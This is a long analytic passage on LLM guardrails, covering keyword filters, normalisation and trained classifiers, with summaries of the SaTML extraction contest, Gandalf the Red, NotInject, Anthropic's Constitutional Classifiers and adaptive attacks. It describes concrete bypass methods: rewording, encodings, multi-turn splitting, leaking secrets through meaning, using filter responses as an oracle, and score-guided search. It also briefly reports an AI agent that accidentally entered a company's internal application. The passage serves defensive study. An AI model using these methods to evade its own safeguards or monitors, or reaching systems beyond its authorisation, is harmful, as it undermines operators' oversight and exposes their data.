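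Another option is to add up the days for which each leaked key works. This total reflects both finding keys and revoking them. Suppose two teams each leak 50 keys at the start of a year. The first team's scanner finds all 50, but the team revokes only ten, each after one day. The other 40 work all year, so the total is 10 + 40 × 365 = 14,610 key-days. The second team's scanner finds only 25, but the team revokes them all after one day. Its total is 25 + 25 × 365 = 9,150 key-days. The second team has less exposure even though its scanner finds half as many keys.

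Key-days have a weakness too, because the danger doesn't always grow in proportion to time. If a thief is equally likely to find a key at any moment, and takes *m* days on average, the chance that the thief finds it within *t* days is

1 − e^(−t/m)

If thieves take 30 days on average to get a leaked key, a team that revokes it after a month has a 63% chance of being too late. Revoking it after one day cuts that chance to about 3%, so responding promptly to alerts prevents nearly all thefts. But if thieves take an hour on average, they will almost certainly have the key within a day, so revoking it after a day is no better than after a month. The team would have to revoke it within five minutes to cut the risk to 8%. Most of the benefit then has to come from push protection or automatic revocation.

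The value of an alert therefore depends heavily on how long thieves take to find a new key, which we can't tell from the Microsoft case. Researchers could measure this with canary tokens, which are fake credentials that notify their owner when someone tries to use them. They would publish the tokens in ordinary-looking repositories and record the time until the first attempt. That time would probably differ between types of key, since thieves have more reason to watch for some than for others.

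Counting key-days also gives a key to a test account the same weight as a key to the customer database. A fair measure would give more weight to keys that open more. Counting break-ins instead wouldn't isolate the effect of scanning, because many have causes that a code scanner can't affect. In November 2026, the software company WorkOS confirmed that a researcher's AI agent had accidentally got into one of its internal applications. The application was reachable from the internet and accepted a predictable credential meant for local development. Removing that credential from the code wouldn't have helped while the application still accepted it.

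The best evidence would come from comparing similar organisations with and without scanning. Simply comparing those that chose to scan with those that didn't would be misleading, because careful companies are more likely to buy a scanner and probably also revoke their keys sooner. GitGuardian's figures can't show how much scanning has reduced harm, since they don't separate repositories by the protection they had.

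Whenever GitHub adds a type of key to push protection, it could run a fairer test by turning on the block for a random half of organisations and leaving the other half with alerts only. It could then compare how many working keys of that type each group leaks and how long they stay active. It would also have to search for the same keys outside the code, or it would count a key that someone shared in a chat message instead as a leak prevented. The test would withhold a useful protection from half the organisations, much as a company does for a few weeks when it introduces a new feature in stages.

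Until someone publishes a comparison of this kind, any estimate of the benefit is largely a matter of judgement. Push protection very likely prevents harm when it blocks a working key in a format it recognises, because the key never reaches the people who search public code. Alerts are much less certain to help, and GitGuardian's retests give little reason to assume that teams will revoke more keys if scanners find more.

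## Why can a determined person get past a keyword filter?

A keyword filter blocks only messages that contain an entry on its list. Many other messages mean the same thing, and the language model behind the filter understands most of them. Unlike a developer who leaks a key by accident, someone trying to beat the filter can reword a message after every refusal until they find a version that the list doesn't cover and the model understands.

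### Words and meanings

Suppose the furniture shop's assistant has been promising refunds that the shop doesn't give. The shop adds "refund" to its list of blocked words. The next customer asks for her money back, so the shop adds "money back". Another asks to be reimbursed, so the shop adds "reimburse". Then someone asks what happens to the amount she paid if she sends the sofa back. Every word in that question also appears in ordinary questions about orders. To block it, the shop would have to block a word like "paid", which would also turn away customers who only want to know whether their payment has arrived.

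None of these customers was trying to get past the filter. An attacker who adapts to the filter can also switch languages, spread a request over several messages, or describe something without naming it.

A single entry such as "refund" blocks an enormous number of messages, but a person can get past it by avoiding that one word. Adding entries never raises the miss rate, but it never lowers the false positive rate either, because a longer list blocks everything the shorter one did and usually more.

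Current products have these limits too. AWS matches its entries exactly and also maintains a ready-made list of profanities. Microsoft allows up to 10,000 entries in a block list, each up to 1,000 characters long. The operator marks each entry as an exact match or a regular expression, and can apply the list to users' prompts or the model's replies. One regular expression can cover "refund", "refunds" and "refunded" because they share a form, but "money back" doesn't share it. Microsoft tells operators that its standard guardrails are enough for most moderation and presents block lists as a way to add terms for a particular use.

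Ready-made lists can go wrong when the setting changes. In October 2020 the Society of Vertebrate Paleontology held its annual meeting online, using software with a profanity filter. According to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2020), the filter blocked words such as "bone", "pubic" and "hell". Palaeontologists can hardly discuss a skeleton without the first two, and the Hell Creek Formation is one of the best-known sources of dinosaur fossils. The organisers had wanted the filter to prevent disruption to the question sessions, but it disrupted them. They could have removed "bone" from the list for that week, but a general-purpose chatbot has to use the same list for palaeontologists and everyone else.

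### What normalisation can repair

Operators can make a keyword list catch more disguised words by normalising the text, which means converting it to one standard form before matching. A program might change capitals to small letters, remove accents and invisible characters, and replace look-alike characters with a single version. The Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, for example, both have a letter that looks like "a", but computers store them as different characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, includes rules for merging variants of the same letter. Those rules do not merge letters from different alphabets, so a filter also needs a separate table of look-alikes.

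Normalisation converts variants of a text to one standard form, so a single entry covers them all. This is well worth doing because the shop presumably wants to block a competitor's name in capitals too, and customers who paste text from a PDF may accidentally include odd characters. AWS and Microsoft don't specify in their instructions how these lists treat capitals or look-alike characters, so an operator should test this before relying on it.

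Each extra step also makes the filter match some text that it shouldn't. If the filter ignores spaces, a list that includes "hell" will block a question about a table "with elliptical legs". If it allows one wrong letter in order to catch misspellings, "bone" will also match "done" and "gone".

Normalisation doesn't help with a change of wording, because "refund" and "money back" stay different however the program treats their letters. To give them the same standard form, the program would have to recognise that they mean the same thing, which is much of what a language model does. Trained classifiers are meant to do something like this.

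### Guarding one known key

A keyword filter is most likely to work when it only has to look for one secret that the operator already knows. Suppose the shop has left its database key in the assistant's system prompt, and a filter withholds any reply that contains the key. The filter doesn't have to account for different wordings of a request. It will also almost never block a harmless reply, because a random 20-character key is very unlikely to appear by chance.

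A reply can reveal information about the key without containing it. A truthful "yes" or "no" to a question about the key might rule out half of the possible keys. That answer gives one bit of information, and each further bit can halve the remaining possibilities.

If the key has 20 characters, each chosen at random from the 62 letters and digits, there are 62²⁰ possible keys. The key therefore holds

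log₂(62²⁰) = 20 × log₂ 62 ≈ 119 bits.

A reply that can take *m* different forms can reveal at most log₂ *m* bits, because each form can at best narrow the key down to a different group. Together, *n* such replies can reveal at most *n* log₂ *m* bits, so nobody can be sure of the whole key until that total reaches 119 bits.

| What the assistant can reply | Possible forms | Most it can reveal | Fewest replies for the whole key |
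|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit | 120 |
| One of 16 standard answers | 16 | 4 bits | 30 |
| One of 1,024 standard answers | 1,024 | 10 bits | 12 |
| Forty words, with two choices for each | 2⁴⁰ | 40 bits | 3 |

The filter barely reduces these numbers. It forbids one of the 62²⁰ 20-character strings that the model could write, and the model can still use any of the others to describe the key.

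These figures are upper limits, and a real conversation will usually reveal much less. The model may refuse to discuss the key or describe it wrongly, and the attacker has to be able to interpret the answer. But the attacker may not need all 119 bits. Once they have learned 99, only about a million possible keys are left, and a program could try them all if the database doesn't limit failed logins.

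The shop could slow the leak by restricting the assistant to a few standard answers, but customers would find it much less useful. If the shop follows OWASP's advice and keeps the key in the lookup program, the replies can't reveal anything about the key, as long as the program never returns it.

### The SaTML competition

Researchers have tested how well this kind of filter holds up against many attackers. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest at SaTML, an academic conference on secure machine learning. The organisers put a secret of six random letters and digits into the system prompt of either OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or Meta's Llama-2 70B. Some teams tried to protect the secret and others tried to extract it.

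A defence could have up to three parts: extra instructions in the system prompt, a short program that filtered the replies, and a second call to a language model to edit or reject them. The filter program had access to the secret, as in the furniture shop example. The organisers also tested each defence on general questions, since a team could otherwise have won by making the assistant refuse everything. Of the 163 registered teams, 39 submitted 72 defences, and the organisers accepted 44 of them.

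Attackers could first practise against every defence as much as they liked, with random secrets. In the scored round, the secret was fixed and they lost points for every chat they started. They had ten guesses at each secret, too few to find it by chance among the roughly 57 billion possible secrets of that length.

Attackers broke all 44 defences at least once. The 65 attacking teams held 137,063 chats, and 35 of the teams extracted at least one secret. About 4% of the chats (5,461) were successful. Even though the defences held in the other 96%, a company with one key to protect could lose it in a single successful chat. The 4% isn't the chance that a new attempt will work, because it includes practice chats and attacks that teams reused after they had worked once.

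The three prize-winning defences went well beyond exact matching. Team Hestia's filter looked for the secret with different capitalisation, without special characters or with one character missing. Team WreckTheLine's filter also recognised several common encodings. Attackers beat these filters by getting the model to express the secret in forms the filters didn't cover.

Team RSLLM's defence destroyed information instead of looking for a string. Its program scrambled the capitals in GPT-3.5's replies, and a language model then restored normal capitalisation. A random six-character secret contains about five letters on average, and whether each is a capital accounts for one bit, so the scrambling removed about 5 of the secret's 36 bits from the spelling of the reply. Successful attackers had the model convey the capitals through the meaning of its reply, which the scrambling left intact.

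All three winning teams also put false secrets in the system prompt as decoys. The decoys delayed attackers but stayed the same across chats, so attackers learned to recognise them.

Six of the seven best defences used Llama-2, even though GPT-3.5 was better at following instructions. Team Hestia thought this was because GPT-3.5 was harder to persuade but, once persuaded, could follow complicated instructions for disguising the secret. Llama-2 was easier to persuade but usually altered the secret only slightly, which the filter could catch. This is one team's impression of two models, but it fits the argument about meaning, because a filter has to recognise more when a model can express the same thing in more ways.

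Longer conversations also helped the attackers. They used four or more messages in 15% of the successful chats but only about 6% of the unsuccessful ones. A filter that checks each message separately may not flag any of them.

Filters can even help an attacker. Some defences responded differently only when a reply contained the real secret, and Debenedetti and colleagues found that teams used this difference to check guesses without using any of their ten allowed guesses. Outside the competition, people noticed in late 2024 that ChatGPT stopped abruptly at certain names, and by trying other names they could work out which ones were on OpenAI's hidden list. The Berkman Klein Center (2024) at Harvard reported that one of them was the name of its own director, Jonathan Zittrain. The AI Incident Database describes these tests and OpenAI's admission that one of its tools had flagged another name,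 David Mayer, by mistake.

The competition's results don't show how long a current assistant would resist attacks, because the models tested are now old and newer ones may be harder to trick. The rules also limited each filter program to 512 characters, and a company could write a much longer one. But the defenders had an unusually easy task, since they knew exactly which six characters to look for. An operator who wants to block misinformation or another customer's data has no such string to look for.

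### *Gandalf the Red*

The SaTML competition showed that keyword filters fail against some attackers, but it didn't measure how much the filters add to a defence. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Gandalf the Red*. They work at Lakera, which sells protection for language models and runs Gandalf, an online game in which players try to get a password out of a chatbot. They randomly assigned players to one of three OpenAI models and one of three kinds of assistant, and varied the order of some levels. Between 1 October and 7 November 2024, 15,448 players sent 279,675 prompts.

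One level relied only on a short instruction not to reveal the password, and another added a keyword check to that instruction. In the general chatbot, the check blocked any reply containing the password and any player message containing "password" or "secret", regardless of capitalization.

| General chatbot | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the player failed, instruction only | 21% | 38% | 20% |
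| Sessions in which the player failed, instruction and keyword check | 52% | 66% | 43% |
| Average prompts per success, instruction only | 4.3 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| Average prompts per success, instruction and keyword check | 21.1 | 22.3 | 16.4 |

With the keyword check, players still got the password in a third to just over half of the sessions, but those who succeeded needed three to five times as many prompts as they did without it. Needing more prompts would put off a casual troublemaker, and it gives an operator more chances to notice the attempts.

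The two levels had different players, though, which makes the comparison less reliable. Only people who had got past the instruction went on to face the keyword check, so the second group was probably better at the game. For the general chatbot, this suggests that the check helped more than the table shows. With the other two kinds of assistant, a summariser and a chatbot limited to one topic, players failed less often with the check than without it in four of the six combinations of model and assistant. An extra check is unlikely to have made the password easier to get, so the difference probably reflects the players' skill.

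Players did better against the keyword check than against a much longer and more detailed instruction, which stopped them in 82% to 93% of sessions with the general chatbot. Pfister and colleagues warn against ranking types of defence on this basis, because they put more work into some defences than others. Some players got past even the level that combined all the defences.

Gandalf's passwords are also easier to extract than a real key. They are ordinary words such as "impeccable", which a player may be able to guess from a few good hints. A word chosen at random from a list of 50,000 holds only about 16 bits of information, while a random 20-character key holds more than seven times as much.

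The keyword check blocked some harmless messages. Pfister and colleagues tested each defence on 1,000 ordinary chatbot messages and on 60 harmless ones written to look suspicious, such as a request for good ways to protect a password. With GPT-4o-mini, the instruction alone blocked none of either kind. Adding the check raised the false positive rate to 2.4% for the ordinary messages and about 24% for the suspicious-looking ones, though the second figure is imprecise because it comes from only 60 messages. These errors happen because harmless messages can contain the same words as attacks. For example, a shop that blocked the word "password" would refuse to help customers who wrote that they had forgotten their password.

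### What keyword filters do well

In the same study, keyword filters worked best when nobody was trying to get past them. With no defence, GPT-3.5 openly gave away the password in 3.9% of its replies to harmless messages, although the users hadn't asked for it. The short instruction stopped these open disclosures, but the password still appeared as an ordinary word in 3.8% of GPT-3.5's replies, 0.8% of GPT-4o-mini's and 3.1% of GPT-4's. With the keyword check, it appeared in none of the three models' replies. With the long instruction, which worked so well against players, the word still appeared in 5% of GPT-4's replies.

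Most of these appearances would have done little harm, since a reader who sees "impeccable" in a sentence about music has no reason to think it is a password. Accidentally disclosing a real key is more serious because a random string in a reply looks like a key. It is also easier to prevent without blocking harmless replies. An output check for that exact string takes almost no computation and catches any reply that repeats the key unchanged.

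Keyword filters also work for other known strings, such as product code names or a web address that the company no longer owns. They take little compute because a program can check a message for thousands of entries in a single pass, without calling another model. The same text always gets the same result until someone changes the list, so the shop can test an entry against last month's chats and see which messages it would have blocked.

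When a customer complains about a refusal, the operator can find the reason. AWS's *GuardrailCustomWord* specifies that the system reports which entry matched and whether it blocked the text. An operator can also set an entry to report matches without blocking. If the furniture shop had done this with "refund" for a week and read the matched messages, it would have found that most were ordinary questions about returns. It could then have removed the entry before turning anyone away.

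## Do trained classifiers close the gap that keyword filters leave?

Trained classifiers close part of the gap. A classifier guardrail learns from examples instead of checking a list, so it can catch a request for "money back" even if its developers only thought of the word "refund". Even experienced testers can need dozens of hours to find a jailbreak that works on most questions against the best classifiers. But adaptive attackers still find such jailbreaks, and some classifiers react to particular words much as a keyword filter does.

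### From examples to a score

Suppose the furniture shop wants a classifier that spots attempts to trick its assistant into promising refunds. A developer gathers thousands of messages and labels each one as an attack or as harmless. The classifier gives every message a score between 0 and 1, and a training program adjusts the classifier to bring the scores closer to the labels. A common measure of the error on one message is

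loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

where p is the score, and y is 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless message. An attack that scores 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, while one that scores 0.1 has a loss of 2.3, so confident mistakes lead to the largest adjustments.

Developers usually build a classifier from a language model that has already learned from large amounts of text that "refund" and "money back" mean similar things. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) describe such a guardrail for Russian and English in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*. They trained a small model to give a single verdict, safe or unsafe. Where they could, they paired each harmful example with a harmless one on the same subject, so that the model couldn't do well just by blocking the subject. They also added disguises, such as swapped characters, to both kinds of example, so that the model wouldn't treat odd-looking text as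 a sign of harm by itself. This only partly worked. In their Russian test, the classifier wrongly flagged 1.6% of ordinary harmless requests but 26% of those typed with the wrong keyboard layout, an easy mistake for anyone who switches between two alphabets.

### Turning the score into a decision

The operator picks a threshold, and the guardrail blocks any message that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless messages. No threshold avoids both missed attacks and false alarms unless every attack scores higher than every harmless message.

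Because attacks were rare, most of the messages the furniture shop's guardrail blocked were harmless, and moving the threshold only partly helps. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are attacks, and its classifier flags 95% of attacks and 1% of harmless requests. It catches 95 attacks but also flags 9,999 harmless requests, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. The table shows results for other thresholds, assuming the raw scores of attacks and of harmless requests follow bell curves of the same width.

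| Threshold | False positive rate | Miss rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 1% | 99 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| As in the example | 1% | 5% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Higher | 0.1% | 19% | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| Highest | 0.01% | 40% | 60 | 100 | 37.5% |

At the highest threshold, a small team could read every alarm, but 40 of the 100 attacks would get through. Real scores won't follow these curves exactly. To keep catching 95 attacks and have half its alarms be real, the service would need a classifier that wrongly flagged only about one harmless request in 10,500.

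The meaning of a 0.5 threshold depends on the proportion of attacks in the training data. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) trained a prompt injection detector on 61,089 harmless messages and 15,666 attacks, or about four to one. If the scores are accurate for that mixture, a message that scores 0.5 is as likely to be an attack as not. In the service above, where harmless requests outnumber attacks by 9,999 to one, the same message would have about a one in 2,600 chance of being an attack.

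Different guardrails can also behave very differently at the same threshold. Kanwat (2026) tested five openly available guardrails in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*. At a threshold of 0.5, Qwen3Guard missed 11% of the harmful items and flagged 28% of the harmless ones, while ShieldGemma missed 72% of the harmful items and flagged under 3% of the harmless ones. The false positive rates should be lower on everyday messages, because the test included some harmless items that guardrails are known to flag wrongly. An operator who installs either guardrail without adjusting the threshold accepts a trade-off between missed harmful items and false positives that someone else chose, perhaps without thinking about it.

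### Trigger words

A classifier can do well in training without learning what an attack is. If "ignore" appears in many of the attacks and few of the harmless messages, the classifier can reduce its loss by giving a high score to anything that contains the word. Li and Liu found that a detector from ProtectAI did something like this. Given a harmless question about whether to ignore a warning in some code, it put most of its weight on "ignore" and flagged the question as an attack.

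Li and Liu built a test set called NotInject to measure how often classifiers flag harmless text because it contains words common in attacks. They ranked words by frequency in known attacks and in ordinary messages, and picked those that ranked much higher in the attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise then removed words that weren't typical of attacks, which left 113 trigger words. Li and Liu had a language model write 339 harmless sentences, a third with one trigger word, a third with two and a third with three, and checked the sentences by hand.

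| Guardrail | NotInject sentences passed | Other harmless messages passed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard (Meta) | 1% | 27% | 97% |
| Deepset | 5% | 34% | 92% |
| Fmops | 6% | 35% | 94% |
| ProtectAI, version 2 | 57% | 86% | 49% |
| Lakera Guard | 88% | 91% | 53% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 99.7% | 95% | 28% |
| GPT-4o, asked to judge | 87% | 91% | 79% |
| InjecGuard | 87% | 86% | 77% |

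The first three guardrails caught nearly all the attacks but also flagged most other messages. Li and Liu compare ProtectAI's 57% with the 50% that a coin toss would score. That comparison is a little misleading because every sentence in NotInject is harmless, so a guardrail that never flagged anything would score 100%. Llama Guard 3 flagged just one of the 339 sentences, but it missed nearly three-quarters of the attacks. A good NotInject score therefore means little unless the guardrail also catches attacks.

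Li and Liu built InjecGuard, which they later renamed PIGuard, to reduce the bias. After training the classifier once, they fed it every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or part of a word), one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any that the classifier flagged had to be a trigger word. They then generated 1,000 harmless messages containing these tokens, added them to the training data and retrained the classifier from scratch. The share of NotInject sentences it let through rose from 64% to 87%, and the share of attacks it caught rose from 76% to 77%. A standard method for reducing this kind of bias did almost as well on NotInject but cut the share of attacks caught to 66%.

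An earlier step in their work had made the bias worse. When they added attacks hidden in formats such as emails and spreadsheets to the training data, the classifier caught more attacks (76%, up from 70%) but passed fewer NotInject sentences (64%, down from 75%). A developer who measured only the attacks caught would have missed that drop.

Newer guardrails do better. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that WildGuard wrongly flagged 0.9% of the NotInject sentences with one trigger word and 2.7% of those with three. For Granite, the worst of the guardrails it discusses, the rate rose from 1.8% to 10.6%. Two more trigger words don't make a sentence's meaning six times more suspicious, so Granite's results still seem to depend partly on the number of these words. ShieldGemma flagged none of the sentences, but this is less impressive because Kanwat found that it missed many harmful items.

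These results may also overstate how well guardrails work in specialised settings. Li and Liu warn that their general sentences may not represent fields such as medicine or finance. *CAPTURE* (2025) therefore generates harmless messages with the same trigger words for six domains, and trains separate detectors for assistants for Python code, films and shares. A detector trained on general attacks may well flag ordinary messages about ignoring delivery notices or cancelling orders, so the furniture shop could do something similar by collecting such messages.

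### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The strongest evidence for classifiers comes from Anthropic's work on the much narrower problem of stopping people from using its models to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language for what the model may and may not discuss. For chemical weapons, for example, the rules allow explanations of school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. Listing what is allowed gives the classifier harmless examples close to the forbidden ones.

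A language model without safety training then wrote requests and answers covering both lists. The researchers varied these examples by translating them, rewording them and applying known jailbreak techniques, and they used another model to generate new attacks. They added a large pool of harmless messages and trained two classifiers on the combined data, one for the user's input and one for the model's reply. The reply classifier updates its score after every token and stops the reply once the score passes a threshold, so the user may see the beginning of a blocked answer.

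To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single approach that works on nearly all questions in a field. About 183 took an active part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours, but the estimate is so uncertain that Sharma and colleagues claim only "over 3,000". The attackers tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and an answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as an unprotected model would give. None of the 113 reports they submitted answered all ten questions, but nine answered more than six.

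Some of these partial successes exploited the scoring more than the classifiers. Attackers asked milder versions of the questions, or got the model to write such long answers that some of the content earned points. One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but a software fault had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the reply. A guardrail can therefore flag a reply correctly and still fail because another program acts on the flag too late.

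The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. The test showed that a very strict classifier can be hard to bypass, but no company could sell a chatbot that refuses so many requests.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version using a smaller model and a longer list of permitted content. They chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives below fixed limits on several sets of harmless requests. In automated tests with chemical-weapons questions, this version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to under 5%. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. It also added about 24% to the cost of running the model.

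The thousands of hours of attacks and the 0.38% increase in refusals come from different systems, though people sometimes quote them together. The attackers worked against a version that refused 44% of traffic. The later figure comes from a version that had not been through thousands of hours of attacks.

The researchers also replayed a sample of the attackers' messages to see what each part of the defence contributed. The attacks succeeded 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with ordinary safety training. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The success rate was only 16% even against the unprotected model, probably because attackers had changed the questions so much to get past the classifiers.

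### What later testing found

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, describes two weaknesses in the 2025 design. Attackers could spread a harmful request across harmless-looking text so that the input classifier missed it. They could also have the model disguise its reply so that it made sense only when read with the question, which the output classifier wasn't given.

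The solution was an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the question. It was harder to bypass but used 50% more compute. To reduce this, a smaller classifier screened every exchange first and sent only those it flagged, about 10% of the total, to the exchange classifier. A false alarm at the first stage then uses a little more compute instead of causing a refusal, so the threshold for flagging can be low.

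The final system uses a first stage that needs even less computation, called a linear probe. While a language model writes, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent the text so far. The probe turns a weighted sum of these numbers into a score. For one mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. During training they averaged the score over 16 tokens, because otherwise a single odd word could stop a harmless reply. The probe sent about 5.5% of real traffic to the second stage, which combined the probe's score with a separate classifier's score to produce the final one.

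| System | Attackers' queries | High-risk jailbreaks found | Computing cost compared with the 2025 design | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found only one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. No jailbreak got the model to answer all eight.

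The large fall in cost is hard to dispute. The gain in security over the earlier two-stage system is much less certain, because it rests on a difference between one jailbreak and five. If the final system were no better than the earlier one, and each query had the same small chance of success, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with a nearly even chance of finding no more than one. Even at the 2025 design's rate, the chance of finding no more than one would be about 12%.

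Cunningham and colleagues compare their final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. Most of that improvement didn't come from the new design, since their rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073% of requests. Still, 0.05% is very low. In a service with a million requests, 100 of them attacks, it would mean 500 refusals. If 95 of those refusals were attacks, about one refusal in five would be correct, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in the earlier example.

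The lack of a universal jailbreak in these tests is only limited evidence that the system can resist one. Paid attackers didn't find one for the earlier two-stage system either, but Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (2026) announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

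### The classifiers on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also relies on classifiers for its most capable models. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. To prevent misuse, the company trains the model to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers on the system as a whole, and searches its records for abuse afterwards. With GPT-5.6, the previous generation, it added classifiers that read the model's activations, which are presumably similar to Anthropic's probes.

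A separate set of classifiers checks Astra's reasoning and actions, and stops the model if it seems to be doing something unauthorised. This differs from detecting jailbreaks because the user may have done nothing wrong. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that a company runs through OpenAI's API stops. OpenAI expects some false alarms, including on long tasks and on work with no obvious connection to security. This isn't surprising, since nearly everything the monitor checks will be legitimate.

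OpenAI says its production classifiers make jailbreaks much more difficult. This is plausible given Anthropic's results, but the jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) can't confirm it because they leave out those classifiers. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI presents this as an improvement in the model's own training.

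### Why fixed tests overstate robustness

Developers often test a guardrail on a fixed collection of known attacks. These tests take little effort, are easy to repeat, and can show that an update has broken something. But the guardrail's training data may include the same attacks or very similar ones. Oblakov and colleagues' classifier missed only four of 4,417 Russian prompt injections, but when they checked for overlap, they found that at least 27% of those test items were also in the training data. Five of the eight disguises in their main robustness test had also appeared in training. They acknowledge this overlap and say that they did not test any attacker who adapts to the classifier.

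Removing the overlap wouldn't solve the problem, because attackers aren't limited to the attacks in the collection. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that an adaptive search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of four detectors and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. In Li and Liu's own fixed test, PIGuard had caught 77% of the attacks. The two percentages measure slightly different things, but a team that expected to stop three-quarters of attacks might stop fewer than a third.

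An adaptive attacker looks for exactly the cases that a trained classifier gets wrong. Ordinary uses of machine learning don't have this problem. A classifier that recognises most photographs of chairs will also do well on new ones, because nobody designs chairs to confuse it. Nasr and colleagues note that many successful injections didn't look harmful or openly contradict the user, so a detector couldn't have flagged them without also flagging many more harmless messages.

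A fixed test can also unfairly favor a new model over older ones. OpenAI built its fixed test for Astra from attacks designed to beat earlier GPT models, and says those models' low scores are therefore expected. To try to make the comparison fairer, it took half the attacks from an attacker it hadn't used in Astra's training. It also ran a second test in which attackers could respond to the model's answers over several turns. The model passes that test only if it gives no harmful help in any of a set number of attempts. This pass rule is closer to what an operator needs to know, because an attacker may need only one success.

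Kanwat's study shows how much results can differ between the two kinds of test. It concerns attacks that lead a guardrail to judge harmless text instead of the harmful request next to it. Kanwat retrained one guardrail to score a message at least as high as its most harmful part. This cut the success rate of attack versions not in the training data from 75% to between 0.8% and 1.6%, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary text. From this result alone, a developer could reasonably have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

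Kanwat then ran an automated search that used the retrained guardrail's scores to adjust its attempts. It succeeded on 47 of 50 items, usually by finding an arrangement of the text that the training hadn't covered. For 26 of the 47, adding harmless text without the original trick also worked, so fixing that trick completely would still have left a more general weakness.

Nasr and colleagues' search also had access to the detectors' scores. This helps an attacker a great deal, because a drop from 0.98 to 0.91 shows that a change was in the right direction, which a plain refusal doesn't show. Operators should therefore keep the scores private. But anyone can download an open guardrail such as PIGuard and practise on their own copy, and Nasr and colleagues' human testers also succeeded with only limited feedback.

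### What a beatable filter is worth

A classifier can still be useful because most people who misuse a chatbot won't run an automated search or spend a week on an attack. Nasr and colleagues beat every detector they tried, but still call detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. A classifier that can be beaten can also be worth using if it makes an attack take longer than the result is worth to the attacker.

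The time the AI Security Institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the Institute's Xander Davies attributes the increase to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers, rather than to the models' greater general ability. He also says that protection varies widely. One model took about five hours to jailbreak on a narrow set of questions about biological misuse but far less time on other harmful subjects.

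The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. These were skilled testers, so a beginner might take far longer or give up. Six hours would deter someone who is merely curious, but it would hardly matter to a criminal group that expects to make money from the answers.

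Getting past a classifier can also leave the attacker with a worse model. Cunningham and colleagues applied two of the successful disguises to difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% correctly without a disguise, 32% with one and 49% with the other. This matters for a complicated task because an amateur may not notice which answers are wrong. Sharma and colleagues give a simple calculation that assumes an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step. If a process has ten steps and the chances are independent, the attacker gets all ten answers only 0.6% of the time. They stress that this is an illustration. It probably overstates the classifier's protection, since a real attacker can try a failed step again or look it up elsewhere.

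The argument that classifiers help by making jailbreaks take more work is weakest for universal jailbreaks, because one person can do the work and thousands can use the result. If someone spends 30 hours finding a jailbreak and shares it with 1,000 people, that is less than two minutes of work per user. The classifier's value then depends on how soon the developer learns of the jailbreak and blocks it. The AI Security Institute has helped with this by testing companies' systems before criminals do. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that its work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks.

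Blocked messages can also reveal an attacker who is still searching for one that gets through, since an ordinary customer is unlikely to trigger hundreds of blocks in an afternoon. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk and uses more context when monitoring them. The attacker can use many accounts or practise on an open model, but both take more effort than sending another message.

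## Can any filter outside the model be complete?

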